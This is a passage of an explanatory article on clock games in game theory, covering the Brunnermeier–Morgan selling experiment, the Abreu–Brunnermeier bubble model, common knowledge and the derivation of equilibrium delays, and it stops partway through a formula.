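# Clock games: when to act on a private signal that rivals also receive at different times

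## What a clock game is and how to recognise one

A clock game is a timing problem in game theory in which each player learns privately, and at a different moment, that the time to act has come. Waiting a little longer increases the potential gain, but players collect it only if they act before too many others do. Economists developed the theory to explain why investors keep assets they know are overpriced, and it may also apply to currency attacks, product launches and revolutions.

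### Six sellers, three slots

In *Clock Games* (2008), Brunnermeier and Morgan had groups of six Berkeley students each hold one unit of an asset whose price started at 1 and grew by 2 per cent a period. At a random date the asset's true value stopped growing, but the price kept rising. Over the next 50 periods (90 in some sessions), each student received a private message, at her own random time, that the price now exceeded the true value. As soon as three of the six had sold, the price collapsed to the true value, and the other three received only that.

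Suppose the true value stops growing in period 130, at 13.5, and every holder plans to sell five periods after her message, which is about the delay Brunnermeier and Morgan calculate for a 50-period window. One possible run, with invented message dates, goes like this:

| Holder | Message arrives | Planned sale | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 134 | 139 | 16.1 |
| B | 141 | 146 | 18.5 |
| C | 150 | 155 | 22.2 |
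| D | 152 | 157 | 13.5 |
| E | 166 | 171 | 13.5 |
| F | 177 | 182 | 13.5 |

D knew from period 152 that the asset was overpriced, but waited and missed out by two periods. If D had sold immediately, D would have taken the last slot at 20.9 and C would have received 13.5. E and F never had a decision to make, because the price collapsed before either received a signal.

The parts of the game, with the symbols economists use for them, are these:

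- The turning point, t₀, is the unknown date after which a player who moves in time does better than one still waiting when the game ends. Here it is period 130. It has the same small chance of arriving in every period, λ, which is 1 per cent in the experiment.
- The awareness window, η, is the length of time after the turning point within which every player receives the signal. All the players know how long it is.
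- The signal reaches player i at time tᵢ, somewhere between t₀ and t₀ + η. That is when her clock starts.
- The reward for waiting grows at rate g. A player who moves successfully at time t receives e^(gt).
- There are K slots for I players, here three for six. With very many small players only the share matters, and its symbol is κ.
- Players left behind receive e^(gt₀), the price at the turning point, however high the price has climbed since.
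- The delay, τ, is how long a player waits between receiving the signal and moving. It is the only thing she chooses.

Brunnermeier and Morgan also require that the growth rate g exceed λ, so that there is enough to gain from waiting, and that the window not be too long. If it were, holders would fear a collapse before their message came and would sell without waiting for it.

A player who receives a signal knows when it arrived but not how many rivals heard earlier. C hears in period 150, so the turning point lies somewhere between periods 100 and 150. If it was period 150, C is the first to hear; if it was period 100, C is the last. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, use this uncertainty to explain why professional traders leave well-known mispricing alone. With the experiment's numbers, the chance that the turning point fell in the earlier half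 of the range is about 56 per cent, so C is slightly more likely to have heard late than early. Because the price has not collapsed, C can infer that fewer than three people have sold, but the price adds nothing else, since it moves with the date, which C already knows. Anywhere from none to all five of the others may have heard, and C cannot be certain that everyone has until period 200.

The fund manager Stanley Druckenmiller stayed in internet stocks he knew to be overvalued and resigned after heavy losses in April 2000. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) quotes his explanation of the mistake: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

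C can weigh the gain from waiting one more period against the risk that the game ends first. The hazard rate measures that risk. It is the chance that the game ends in the next instant, given that it has not ended yet. Waiting a period earns about 2 per cent, while the expected loss is the hazard rate times the size of the drop. In period 150 the price is 20.1. If the true value is 13.5, C should wait as long as the hazard rate is below about 6 per cent a period. If the turning point came as early as period 100, the true value is only 7.4 and the limit is about 3 per cent. C has to average over all such cases, and the hazard rate depends on how long the other five plan to wait.

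Because of that circularity, the solution has to be an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only her own. When players cannot see each other move, the equilibrium in which they all follow the same rule has each player wait the same length of time after her own signal and then move.

### Between a race and a waiting contest

Economists sort most timing games into two families. In a preemption game, such as a race between firms to an invention, the first to move does best. In a war of attrition, the last to move does best. For example, when two animals contest a piece of food, both lose something for every minute the contest lasts, and the one that holds out longer gets the food. In *Caller Number Five and related timing games* (2008), Andreas Park and Lones Smith distinguish the two families by the effect of having more players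 move before you, which helps you in a war of attrition and hurts you in a preemption game.

A clock game has both features. Among the three who sell in time, later sellers earn more, so C earns more than B, and B more than A. The fourth seller and everyone after earn the least, even though the fourth may sell only a moment after the third. So every player has a reason to wait and also a preemption motive, the wish to move just before others do. Abreu and Brunnermeier describe the same mixture for a market with many traders. The traders depend on one another because it takes a share κ of them selling to burst a bubble, but they are also rivals because no more than that share can get out before it bursts.

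Park and Smith had already studied games in which payoffs peak for players who move in the middle of the order, but mostly with players who all have the same information. A clock game adds private signals that arrive at different times. Its most visible symptom, a long quiet spell followed by a sudden rush, is weak evidence of a clock game because it can occur without these signals. *Rushes in Large Timing Games* (Anderson, Smith and Park, 2017) shows that when payoffs are hump-shaped in the order of moving, a sudden rush occurs in every equilibrium.

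### What everyone knows and what is common knowledge

By period 177 in the example, all six holders have received the message. If the price were still up, they would not necessarily all sell at once, because the content of the message is mutual knowledge (everyone knows it) but not common knowledge, which would require that everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain the gap with an old puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that she is. If k children are muddy, they all answer no the first k − 1 times, and on the kth question the muddy ones answer yes. When two or more are muddy, every child already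 knew that at least one was, yet without the announcement none of them could ever have worked out whether she was muddy herself.

If k = 2 and the muddy children are Alice and Bob, each sees mud on the other. But Alice doesn't know whether she is muddy herself, so she can't rule out that Bob sees none. The father's public statement removes that doubt and every further doubt about what the children know about each other's knowledge. If he had told each child privately, without the others noticing, it would have had no effect.

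The signals in a clock game are private in this way, and they arrive at different times. Every holder has heard by t₀ + η, period 180 at the latest. But a holder can be sure of that only once a full window has passed since her own message, so it may take until period 230 before everyone knows that everyone has heard, and until 280 before everyone knows that everyone knows this. Each further level of knowledge takes another 50 periods, so the news never becomes common knowledge.

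If it were common knowledge among all six that the price would collapse in period 200, each would want to sell just ahead of the others, in 199. Foreseeing that, each would prefer 198, and so on back until nobody waited at all. Brunnermeier and Morgan point out that this argument, called backward induction, needs a commonly known date to start from, which a clock game doesn't have.

One of the two computer scientists behind the puzzle's analysis has since come to think that the standard definition is too strict. Taken literally, it means that people who shake hands on a deal never have common knowledge of the deal, because they don't perceive the handshake at exactly the same moment. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) ties knowledge to events instead of instants. When a message goes by carrier pigeon, for example, the sender would have common knowledge as she releases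 the bird, and the receiver as it lands seven or eight hours later. By that definition the six holders would seem to have common knowledge of the overpricing, each as her own message arrives, provided every message is sure to arrive. But they would not necessarily stop waiting. They are competing for three slots, and the order of the sales decides who gets paid, so they cannot manage without a shared date as the two generals can in Gonczarowski and Moses's own example, where both only need to be ready by sundown.

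### Where the idea came from

In an example from Halpern and Moses's work on computer networks, a processor called R2 sends a message to another called D2, and the message arrives either at once or after a short lag ε. Neither processor can tell which happened. Each further layer of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε to establish, so the message's content never becomes common knowledge, even though the message always arrives. If the processors share a clock and R2 writes the sending time on the message, its content becomes common knowledge ε after that time.

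Morris (1995), in *Co-operation and Timing*, applied the idea of unsynchronised clocks to economics. N players each decide when to start working. Work is costly and brings a reward only while everyone works. Each player sees only her own clock, and the clocks start at slightly different moments. Morris proves that if the reward is less than N times the cost, nobody ever works, however small the differences between the clocks. This is because, when the player who plans to start at the earliest clock reading begins work, the others can all be working only if her clock is the slowest, which has a 1 in N chance. Full cooperation is possible if the clocks are perfectly synchronised.

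Near the end Morris sketches a variant in which conditions become ripe at a random time and each player hears of it within a short interval. Those are already the signals of a clock game. The rivalry is missing, though: Morris's players would all be happy to move together. (In the later *Coordination, timing and common knowledge* (2014), Morris treats timing frictions in general as close relatives of missing information.)

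Abreu and Brunnermeier added rivalry. In their 2002 paper, the mispricing stays the same size, but betting against it costs money every period, so traders put off the bet. In their 2003 paper, the price keeps growing and traders hold the asset as it rises. These traders benefit from the lack of synchronisation that hurts Morris's workers, because it lets them profit from the bubble.

Both of those papers assume a vast number of small traders. Brunnermeier and Morgan assume only a handful, each large enough to affect the outcome, and gave this class of games its name. In the abstract of their Berkeley working paper, *Clock Games*, they introduce "the notion of clock games" and promise an experimental test. The journal version, *Clock games*, appeared in 2010.

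### A checklist

In slides for a talk on the paper, Brunnermeier and Morgan list four features that such problems share: the time must be right, there is room for only a limited number of players, those who move early take more risk, and nobody is sure when rivals will move. These features can be turned into questions and combined with one about reversibility to test whether a situation is a clock game.

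1. Is there a date before which moving is a mistake and after which it pays to have moved? Their example is a revolt against Mobutu, the long-time ruler of Zaire. Rebels who move too soon face him at full strength, and those who move too late find the power vacuum filled.
2. Does a successful move pay more the longer a player waits? If not, everyone moves on hearing the news, and the situation is a plain race.
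3. Do a limited number of moves end the game, at a loss to those still waiting? If latecomers lose nothing, nobody has a reason to hurry. If success needs every player to move, it is Morris's problem instead.
4. Do players learn of the date privately and at different times, without knowing how many others already know? If they all learn together, backward induction works and the waiting unravels.
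5. Is the move hard to take back? A player who can move and return for free is never really forced to choose her moment.

The number of players and whether they can see each other move affect how long they wait, but not whether the situation is a clock game.

Brunnermeier and Morgan also give the example of launching a high-tech product. Waiting lowers the cost of production, but waiting too long lets a rival enter the market. The third question is hard to answer here, because a rival's entry often shrinks the market without closing it, and a smaller loss weakens the motive to preempt. AI developers face a similar decision when they can either release a capability or hold it back, and they may also have to decide when to stop. It is an open question whether either decision passes all five tests, and whether one early move would start a cascade, in which each developer acts because it saw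 another act first.

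## Solving the game with many small players: the bubble model

The wait is easiest to calculate when there are many players, each too small to end the game alone. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) solved this case for a stock market in which professional traders know that prices are too high.

### The market

Two groups trade in this market. The professionals are rational, and together they have more than enough money to bring the price down, but each can hold or sell only a limited number of shares. The others, whom Abreu and Brunnermeier call behavioural traders, keep the price up. They believe a new economy has arrived in which the price will grow at the same rate for ever, and they wrongly expect an early warning if that changes. Whenever the price dips below this growth path, they buy whatever is on offer until their money runs out, which happens once a share κ of the professionals has sold.

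At date 0 the price is 1. From then on it grows at rate g, which is higher than the interest rate r, so the price at date t is e^(gt). Until the turning point t₀ the growth is deserved. (Abreu and Brunnermeier have in mind booms like those in railways, electricity and the internet, which began with real gains in productivity.) After t₀ nothing backs a fraction β of the price, and β rises with the time since t₀. In the simplest case the true value grows only at the interest rate after t₀, and then

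β(t − t₀) = 1 − e^(−(g − r)(t − t₀)).

If the price grows by 2 per cent a period, as in the Berkeley experiment, and the interest rate is zero, the excess is 18 per cent of the price ten periods after the turning point and 59 per cent after 45 periods.

As in the six-seller game, the turning point has the same small chance λ of arriving in each period if it hasn't come yet. Its date follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it has come by date t is 1 − e^(−λt). Because λ stays constant, a trader who hears at date 100 faces the same problem as one who hears at date 600, so one rule can suit both.

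Professionals learn of the mispricing at a constant rate from t₀ until t₀ + η, when all of them know. By t₀ + ηκ, enough of them know to burst the bubble together. Abreu and Brunnermeier call mispricing a "bubble" only if it lasts beyond this date, because before then the traders who knew could not have corrected the price.

Traders can't see each other sell. The price stays exactly on its path until a share κ has sold, and then it drops to the true value. This assumption is important because t₀ is the only thing the traders don't know. If each sale moved the price a little, they would learn from the first dip that selling had begun and could work out t₀.

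The bubble also has a maximum age. If the professionals never sell enough to burst it, it bursts anyway at t₀ + τ̄, when the excess reaches its largest possible share of the price, β̄. Such a final date should make bubbles harder to sustain, because backward induction can start from it.

### What a trader can infer

Like seller C, a trader who hears at date tᵢ knows only that t₀ lies between tᵢ − η and tᵢ, with the earlier dates slightly more likely. In lecture notes on the paper, also titled *Bubbles and Crashes*, Jonathan Levin (2006) derives her probability that the turning point had come by date t₀:

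Φ(t₀ | tᵢ) = (e^(λη) − e^(λ(tᵢ − t₀))) / (e^(λη) − 1).

With λ at 1 per cent and a window of 90 periods, this formula gives a 61 per cent chance that the turning point came at least 45 periods ago, in which case at least half of the traders heard before she did.

She learns more from the fact that the bubble is still there. Suppose she expects it to burst L periods after the turning point. If it is still standing at date t, the turning point must have come later than t − L. As time passes she can rule out one early date after another, and the range that remains, from t − L to tᵢ, gets shorter. The bubble bursts in the next instant only if t₀ sits at the very beginning of that range. If she has waited s periods since her signal, the range is L − s periods long, and the density of the exponential distribution at its early end gives the hazard rate:

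h = λ / (1 − e^(−λ(L − s))).

The hazard rate rises as she waits and grows without limit as s approaches L, because the bubble must burst by tᵢ + L. If L is longer than the window, the bubble cannot burst before tᵢ + L − η, so the hazard rate is zero until then.

### When to sell

Suppose the trader plans to sell at date t. If the bubble bursts at some earlier date u, she gets only the post-crash price, (1 − β)p(u). If it lasts until t, she gets the full price. Write Π(t) for her probability that the bubble bursts by date t and π(t) for the corresponding density. Her expected payoff, discounted at the interest rate, is

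∫ e^(−ru) (1 − β) p(u) π(u) du + e^(−rt) p(t) (1 − Π(t)),

with the integral running from tᵢ to t, less a small transaction cost whose present value is the same at every date. To find the best date, differentiate with respect to t and divide by e^(−rt)p(t). What is left is

(g − r)(1 − Π) − βπ.

The first term is the extra growth she earns by holding on a little longer, provided the bubble has lasted. The second is the chance that it bursts in that moment, multiplied by the share of the price she would lose. She should hold while the difference is positive and sell when it reaches zero. Since the hazard rate h is π/(1 − Π), she sells as soon as

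h = (g − r) / β.

This is the sell-out condition. If a crash would destroy half the price and the bubble's growth rate g exceeds the interest rate r by 2 percentage points a period, holding is profitable until the hazard rate reaches 4 per cent a period. If a crash would destroy the entire price, the limit is 2 per cent. A hazard rate below g − r therefore never justifies selling, even if the crash would destroy the entire price.

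Abreu and Brunnermeier also show that a trader sells everything or nothing, because she is indifferent to risk and pays a fixed cost to trade. Risk-averse traders would sell gradually. Modelling this would complicate the calculations and, in Abreu and Brunnermeier's view, add little insight.

Abreu and Brunnermeier's Proposition 1 is that a trader who has sold doesn't return to the market before the crash. Selling is worth the transaction cost only if she stays out long enough to avoid some real chance of a crash, which means until some traders who heard slightly later have sold too. In equilibrium she can't return before those traders do. But they are in the same position towards traders who heard later still, and so on, so nobody can be the first to return. The proof assumes that a trader who is out of the market believes that everyone who heard before her is out as well. They suspect that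 this holds in every equilibrium but could not prove it, so they include it in their definition of equilibrium.

### How long everyone waits

The remaining unknown is L, the life of the bubble, which depends on how long the traders wait. In lecture slides on the model, Brunnermeier first supposes that everyone sells on hearing, so that the bubble bursts at t₀ + ηκ. With the experiment's window of 90 periods and half of the traders needed to burst the bubble, but a crowd of tiny traders in place of six students, it would burst at t₀ + 45. A trader who had just heard would face a hazard rate of 2.8 per cent a period. Because a crash would cost her only 59 per cent of the price, she should not sell until the hazard rate reaches 3.4 per cent, nearly ten periods later. Immediate selling is therefore not an equilibrium.

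Now let everyone wait τ periods, so that the bubble lasts ηκ + τ. When a trader sells, she has also waited τ, and the range of turning points she still considers possible is ηκ periods long, whatever τ is. The hazard rate at the moment of sale is therefore

h* = λ / (1 − e^(−ληκ)),

and it is the same whether everybody waits one period or fifty. The potential loss does depend on the wait. The longer everyone holds, the larger the excess grows, and the lower the hazard rate a trader will put up with. The two sides of the sell-out condition meet when the excess reaches

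β* = (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ)) / λ.

This is Proposition 3. Traders wait as long as it takes the excess to grow to β*, minus the ηκ periods that pass before enough of them know.

In the example, h* is 0.01/(1 − e^(−0.45)), or 2.76 per cent, and β* is 72.5 per cent. At 2 per cent growth, the excess takes 64.5 periods to reach that size. Enough traders know by t₀ + 45, so each waits 19.5 periods after her signal. As a check, a hazard rate of 2.76 per cent times a loss of 72.5 per cent gives an expected loss of 2 per cent a period, which equals what the trader earns by holding.

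When the bubble bursts, half of the professionals have sold. Another 22 per cent know that the price is too high but are still waiting to sell, and the remaining 28 per cent haven't heard yet. A trader who reaches her selling date always gets the full price, because if half of the others had heard before her, the bubble would already have burst. Her only risk is that it bursts during the 19.5 periods before that date.

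The results are very sensitive to the window:

| Window | Enough traders know at | Each trader waits | Bubble bursts at | Price falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | t₀ + 5 | 0.1 | t₀ + 5.1 | 10% |
| 50 | t₀ + 25 | 4.2 | t₀ + 29.2 | 44% |
| 90 | t₀ + 45 | 19.5 | t₀ + 64.5 | 72% |
| 130 | t₀ + 65 | 91.1 | t₀ + 156.1 | 96% |

With a window of 130 periods, everyone has known about the overpricing for 26 periods by the time the price crashes. With a window of ten, traders sell almost as soon as they hear. If the window shrinks to nothing, the bubble disappears, as it should when everyone has the same information.

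The window η and the critical share κ enter the formula only as a product, so doubling the share of traders needed has the same effect as doubling the window. Faster growth also makes the fall larger, because it gives traders more reason to stay invested. A higher λ makes the fall smaller. For traders to wait at all, h* must be below (g − r)/β(ηκ), the limit that applies when everyone sells as soon as they hear the signal. Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that it is. If the true value grows at the interest rate after the turning point, this condition reduces to g − r > λ.

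The rule has one exception, for traders who hear very early. The turning point cannot come before date 0, so these traders can rule out part of the usual range. Those who hear before date ηκ all hold until date ηκ + τ*. In the example, anyone who hears before date 45 sells at date 64.5.

The equilibrium depends on the potential loss growing while traders wait. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's 2002 paper, where the mispricing stays the same size, a trader acts when the hazard rate reaches c/β, with c the cost per period of betting against it. If the critical share κ were also constant, both sides of that condition would be the same for every common wait, so the condition could not determine how long traders wait. In *Bubbles and Speculation*, a lecture given at MIT, Caballero explains that Abreu and Brunnermeier solve this by letting κ shrink over time, on the grounds that fewer and fewer behavioural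 traders stay confident that the price is right. The longer everyone waits, the fewer professionals it takes to correct the price, and the riskier it becomes to be late.

### A bubble that traders never burst

Everything so far supposes that the excess can grow to β* before the bubble reaches its maximum age. If it can't, the professionals never burst the bubble. The dividing line is

λ / (1 − e^(−ληκ)) ≤ (g − r) / β̄,

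which is the same as saying that β* is at least as large as the maximum excess β̄. When the condition holds, Proposition 2 applies. The bubble always lasts until t₀ + τ̄, and each trader sells

τ¹ = τ̄ − (1/λ) ln[(g − r) / (g − r − λβ̄)]

periods after her signal. This comes straight from the sell-out condition, with L set to τ̄ and the loss set to β̄.

Suppose the window is still 90 but the bubble cannot last more than 60 periods, by which time the excess is 70 per cent. The limit on the hazard rate is then 2.86 per cent, just above h*, so the condition holds. Each trader plans to sell 17 periods after hearing. The bubble bursts by itself at t₀ + 60, when about 48 per cent of them have sold. Half would not have sold until t₀ + 62, so their selling does not affect the date of the crash.

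This can happen even if the bubble could in principle grow for ever. In the example, h* falls below the growth rate of 2 per cent once the window exceeds about 139 periods. With a longer window, no crash, however large, would make traders sell early enough to cause it, and the bubble lasts until something else ends it.

Later models have kept both kinds of burst. *Optimal Bubble Riding* (Tangpi and Wang, 2022) combines them with an awareness window during which traders join the market, and each wave of arrivals pushes the price up further.

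### Why there is only one equilibrium

Coordination games often have several equilibria, because it is best to do whatever everyone else does. In this one a plan to sell together defeats itself. Suppose a large group of traders all meant to sell on the same date; Abreu and Brunnermeier's example is Friday, 13 April 2001. If the group might be large enough to push total sales past κ, some of its members would get only the post-crash price. Each of them would rather sell a moment earlier. So in equilibrium no trader sells at a time when she thinks more than a share κ may have heard before her. Traders can see the calendar, but a date that everyone foresees makes no difference to the outcome. (An event that nobody foresees is different, since nobody can get in ahead of it.)

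It follows that everyone, apart from the very early traders, waits equally long. Suppose some waited longer than others. The traders who hear just after the longest waiter hold for no longer than she does, so the crash approaches at least as fast for her as it would under a common rule, and her hazard rate is at least h*. By the same reasoning, the shortest waiter's hazard rate is at most h*. But the longest waiter also stands to lose more, because her bubble has had more time to grow, so the sell-out condition cannot hold for both of them.

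Global games, the standard technique in economics for coordination problems with private information, require that each player have more reason to act when the others act earlier. In the bubble model, the opposite can be true. If the other traders sell as soon as they hear, a bubble that is still standing is evidence that few have heard, so a trader has more reason to hold on. If they all intend to hold until some later date, the bubble's survival up to that date is not evidence that few have heard, so she has more reason to sell when that date comes.

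Whether the equilibrium is unique depends on details of the set-up. Araujo and Doblas-Madrid (2026), in *Finite Bubbles, Infinite Bubbles, and Crypto Assets*, find an equilibrium for every length of ride up to a maximum in a market where all traders are rational.

### How backward induction runs out of force

The bubble can last at most 100 periods, and we assume at first that nobody intends to burst it. In a standard model, where t₀ is common knowledge, backward induction would move the crash all the way back to t₀.

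With signals that arrive at different times, the argument starts in the same way. A trader who expects the bubble to last L periods knows that it will be gone by tᵢ + L at the latest, and she sells some time before that, to be safe. The sell-out condition fixes this safety margin. Because the traders hear at different times, it takes a further ηκ periods, 45 in the example, from the first sale until enough of them have sold. The crash therefore moves forward only if the safety margin is longer than 45 periods. With a window of 90, the successive rounds of reasoning look like this:

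| Round | Expected life of the bubble | Safety margin | Best wait | New life of the bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 56.6 | 43.4 | 88.4 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 53.6 | 34.8 | 79.8 |
| 3 | 79.8 | 50.9 | 29.0 | 74.0 |
| 4 | 74.0 | 48.8 | 25.2 | 70.2 |
| 5 | 70.2 | 47.3 | 22.8 | 67.8 |
| Limit | 64.5 | 45.0 | 19.5 | 64.5 |

Each round brings the crash forward by less than the one before, because an earlier crash is smaller and traders who stand to lose less keep a smaller margin. At 64.5 periods, the margin has shrunk to 45 and the crash stops moving earlier. If the maximum age is 60, the margin starts at only 43 periods, and backward induction doesn't advance the crash at all. With no window, any positive margin is enough for backward induction to move the crash back to t₀.

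These rounds assume that everyone uses the same rule, and Abreu and Brunnermeier offer them as intuition. Their formal proof instead compares the players who wait longest with those who wait least.

We can also state this result in terms of what traders know about each other. At t₀ + ηκ, a share κ of them know about the bubble, which would be enough to burst it. But the last of them has only just heard, and for all she knows, the turning point may have come this very moment and she is the first to know. She can be sure that a share κ have heard only after another ηκ periods, at t₀ + 2ηκ. It takes until t₀ + 3ηκ for a share κ to know that a share κ know that a share κ know. In general, the nth level of mutual knowledge among enough traders to burst the bubble arrives at t₀ + nηκ. Since no finite date is late enough for every n, the bubble never becomes common knowledge even among them.

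In the example, these dates are t₀ + 45, t₀ + 90 and t₀ + 135. The bubble bursts at t₀ + 64.5, before half of the traders know that half of them know. With a window of 130, the bubble bursts after the second date, t₀ + 130, but before the third, t₀ + 195.

Each step takes the whole group a full window, as it did for the six sellers, but some traders get there much earlier than others. As Caballero explains, at t₀ + η only the trader who heard first knows that everyone knows. The trader who heard last doesn't know this until t₀ + 2η.

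### Who gains and who pays

In older accounts, professionals tolerate mispricing because they are too cautious or too short of money to correct it. In this model they have the means, and any of them could sell as soon as they learn of the mispricing, but they prefer to wait. Abreu and Brunnermeier conclude that the lack of synchronisation is "a blessing" from the traders' point of view.

In the example, suppose the price at the turning point is 1 and the professionals sell only shares they own. If they all knew t₀, and knew that the others knew it, the bubble would collapse at once and each would have a share worth 1. With signals spread over 90 periods, the first half to receive them sell at prices between 1.48 and 3.63, and get 2.40 on average. The other half are left with shares worth 1, the same as if there had been no bubble. The average across all the professionals is 1.70 a share.

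The extra money comes from the behavioural traders. They bought half of the professionals' shares at an average price of 2.40, and those shares are now worth 1, so they have lost 58 per cent of what they paid. Their presence is also why the theorems that rule out speculative bubbles among rational traders don't apply to this model. If only professionals were trading, and trading brought no other benefit, one trader's gain would be another's loss, and nobody who understood the game would agree to buy at the top. Announcing the turning point to everyone at once would protect the behavioural traders and eliminate the professionals' entire profit from riding the bubble.

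## Solving the game with a few players who cannot see each other move

In the bubble model, half of the traders have always received their signals by t₀ + 45, so each trader is uncertain only about t₀. With six players, the spacing of the signals is also random, so the third may arrive ten periods after the turning point or eighty. Brunnermeier and Morgan handle both uncertainties by recasting the timing game as an auction.

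### From a selling date to an asking price

In the six-seller example, with three slots and a window of 90 periods, the sellers can't see each other sell. A holder who waits therefore learns only that the game is still running, and once it has ended, her plan no longer matters. So she loses nothing by choosing in advance a selling date for each date on which her message might arrive.

Because the price at date t is e^(gt), choosing a date is the same as naming a price. A holder who plans to sell in period 160 is asking for 24.5. The game can be treated as if all six holders submitted their asking prices at the same time. The three who ask least receive what they asked, and the other three receive the true value, e^(gt₀).

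This is a reverse first-price auction with three prizes. It is "reverse" because the bidders are sellers and the lowest bids win, and "first-price" because each winner receives her own bid. A city runs the same kind of auction when it hires the three cheapest of six builders, each at the price they quoted. The unusual part is the outside option, which is what the losers get. It is the same for all of them, but nobody knows its value when she bids. A holder's message is a clue to it, since a later message suggests a later turning point and a higher true value. The message also sets her minimum bid, e^(gtᵢ), the price on the day she receives it.

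Brunnermeier and Morgan also need an upper limit, to rule out an equilibrium in which everybody waits forever. They assume that the game ends no later than a known, very long time after the turning point. In the auction, this works like a secret maximum price above which the buyer rejects every bid.

Although the two versions have the same payoffs, Kang and Camerer (2018), in *Measured Anxiety Affects Choices in Experimental "Clock" Games*, found that players waited less when they watched the price rise than when they had to commit to a selling date in advance.

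### What a slightly higher bid costs

Suppose the other five all wait τ periods after their messages. They then sell in the order in which they heard, so a holder who also waits τ gets a slot if fewer than three of them heard before her. With K slots, write F for the chance that the Kth of the other players' signals came before hers, and f for the corresponding density. At the best asking price,

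(1 − F) · g · e^(g(tᵢ + τ)) = f · (e^(g(tᵢ + τ)) − E[e^(gt₀)]).

The left side is the gain from asking for a little more, which she collects only if she still gets a slot. The right side is the chance that the small increase makes her lose the slot, multiplied by the drop from her asking price to the true value. The true value here is an average, E[e^(gt₀)], over the cases in which she and the Kth of the others heard at the same moment, because a tiny increase makes her lose the slot only in those cases.

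Dividing both sides by (1 − F) and by her asking price gives

g = h · (expected share of the price lost),

where h = f/(1 − F) is the hazard rate. This is the sell-out condition of the bubble model with an interest rate of zero. The difference is in the loss. In the bubble model, a trader who sees the crash knows exactly how old the bubble was and therefore how far the price must fall. Among six players, a crash at the same moment could follow an early turning point or a late one, so she has to average over the possible losses.

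The equation also has solutions in which the delay changes with the date of the signal. Brunnermeier and Morgan discard them because holders who heard late enough would have to bid below their minimum. The only symmetric equilibrium left is a fixed delay. In their 2006 version, they also check that no holder gains by moving her sale far from the planned date. The longer she waits after her signal, the higher the hazard rate and the larger the share of the price she can expect to lose in a crash, so the cost of waiting crosses the fixed gain g only once.

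### The formula

Let T be the time from the turning point to the Kth signal among the other I − 1 players. With six players and three slots, T is the arrival time of the third of five signals scattered at random over the window, which is halfway through on average. The solution depends on averages of exponentials of T, such as the average of e^(λT). Mathematicians call an average of this kind a Kummer function. As a series it is

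M(a, b, x) = 1 + (a/b)·x + [a(a + 1)/(b(b + 1))]·x²/2! + [a(a + 1)(a + 2)/(b(b + 1)(b + 2))]·x³/3! + …

The function M can also be written as an integral, listed in EqWorld's *Degenerate Hypergeometric Equation*. With a = K and b = I, this integral averages e^(xz) over the position z of the Kth signal, measured as a fraction of the window, so the average of e^(λT) is M(K, I, λη).

The hazard rate follows in two steps. For a holder who has just heard, the probability that the turning point came z periods ago is proportional to e^(λz). The density of a tie with the Kth of the others is then proportional to λM, and the chance of being ahead of that player is proportional to M − 1, with the same constant in both. Dividing one by the other gives

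h = λM / (M − 1), where M = M(K, I, λη).

The expected true value after a tie, as a share of the price on the day of the signal, is M(K, I, −(g − λ)η) divided by M(K, I, λη). With both of these in the first-order condition, the delay is

τ = (1/g) · ln[ λ·M(K, I, −(g − λ)η) / (g − (g − λ)·M(K, I, λη)) ].

For the Berkeley numbers (I = 6, K = 3, g = 2 per cent, λ = 1 per cent) and a window of 90, λη is 0.9 and −(g − λ)η is −0.9. Six terms of the series are enough:

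M(3, 6, 0.9) = 1 + 0.4500 + 0.1157 + 0.0217 + 0.0033 + 0.0004 = 1.5911

M(3, 6, −0.9) = 1 − 0.4500 + 0.1157 − 0.0217 + 0.0033 − 0.0004 = 0.6469

The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.01 × 0.6469 / (0.02 − 0.01 × 1.5911), or 1.582. Its logarithm is 0.459, and dividing by 0.02 gives a delay of 22.9 periods. The hazard rate at the moment of sale is 2.69 per cent, and a crash would cost the holder 74 per cent of the price on average. Their product is an expected loss of 2 per cent a period, equal to the growth she earns by holding.

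With a window of 50, the two sums are 1.2898 and 0.7823, and the delay is only 4.8 periods.

### Longer windows, more slots, more players

If holders knew exactly when the others had received the signal, they would keep moving their sales earlier to sell before each other, until little delay was left. A longer window makes the others' selling dates harder to guess, so holders gain less by trying to sell first. In the example, widening the window from 50 to 90 periods lowers the hazard rate at the moment of sale from 4.45 to 2.69 per cent.

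A longer window also gives a holder a reason to sell sooner. The turning point is likely to have come longer before her signal, so the price has risen further above the true value. If the crash came on the day of her signal, she would expect to lose 39 per cent of the price with a window of 50 and 59 per cent with a window of 90. Brunnermeier and Morgan prove that the lower hazard rate always outweighs this effect, so delay increases with the window for any number of players and slots.

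More slots mean that more of the others must sell before the game ends, so the hazard rate is lower and everybody waits longer. For six players and a window of 90, the formula gives:

| Slots | Hazard rate at sale | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 22.9 |
| 4 | 2.2% | 63.9 |
| 5 | 1.9% | no limit |

In the last row, the hazard rate is below the 2 per cent growth rate, so the holders wait until the game is about to end by itself.

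Adding players without adding slots shortens the delay instead, because more signals fall within the same window and the third one comes sooner. With three slots and a window of 90, each player waits 41.9 periods if there are five players, 22.9 if there are six, 14.9 if there are seven and 4.1 if there are twelve. The sixth player cuts the delay by about 45% and the seventh by about 35%.

### When the restrictions fail

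The first of Brunnermeier and Morgan's two restrictions is that the growth rate g must exceed λ. As λ approaches g, the delay shrinks to zero. If λ is higher than g, the formula gives a negative delay. In that case, the expected loss from waiting exceeds the growth even if all the others sell as soon as they receive their signals. A holder would rather have sold before her signal came, so no rule that starts at the signal can be an equilibrium.

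The second restriction is a cap on the window. The longest window allowed, η̄, solves

M(K, I, λη̄) = Ig / (Ig − (I − K + 1)λ).

For the Berkeley numbers the right-hand side is 1.5, which puts the cap at about 79 periods. The experiment's longer window, 90 periods, is above it. This doesn't invalidate the predicted delay of 22.9, because the cap is a sufficient condition and stricter than hidden moves require. The formula works as long as the hazard rate exceeds g, which is the same as

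M(K, I, λη) < g / (g − λ).

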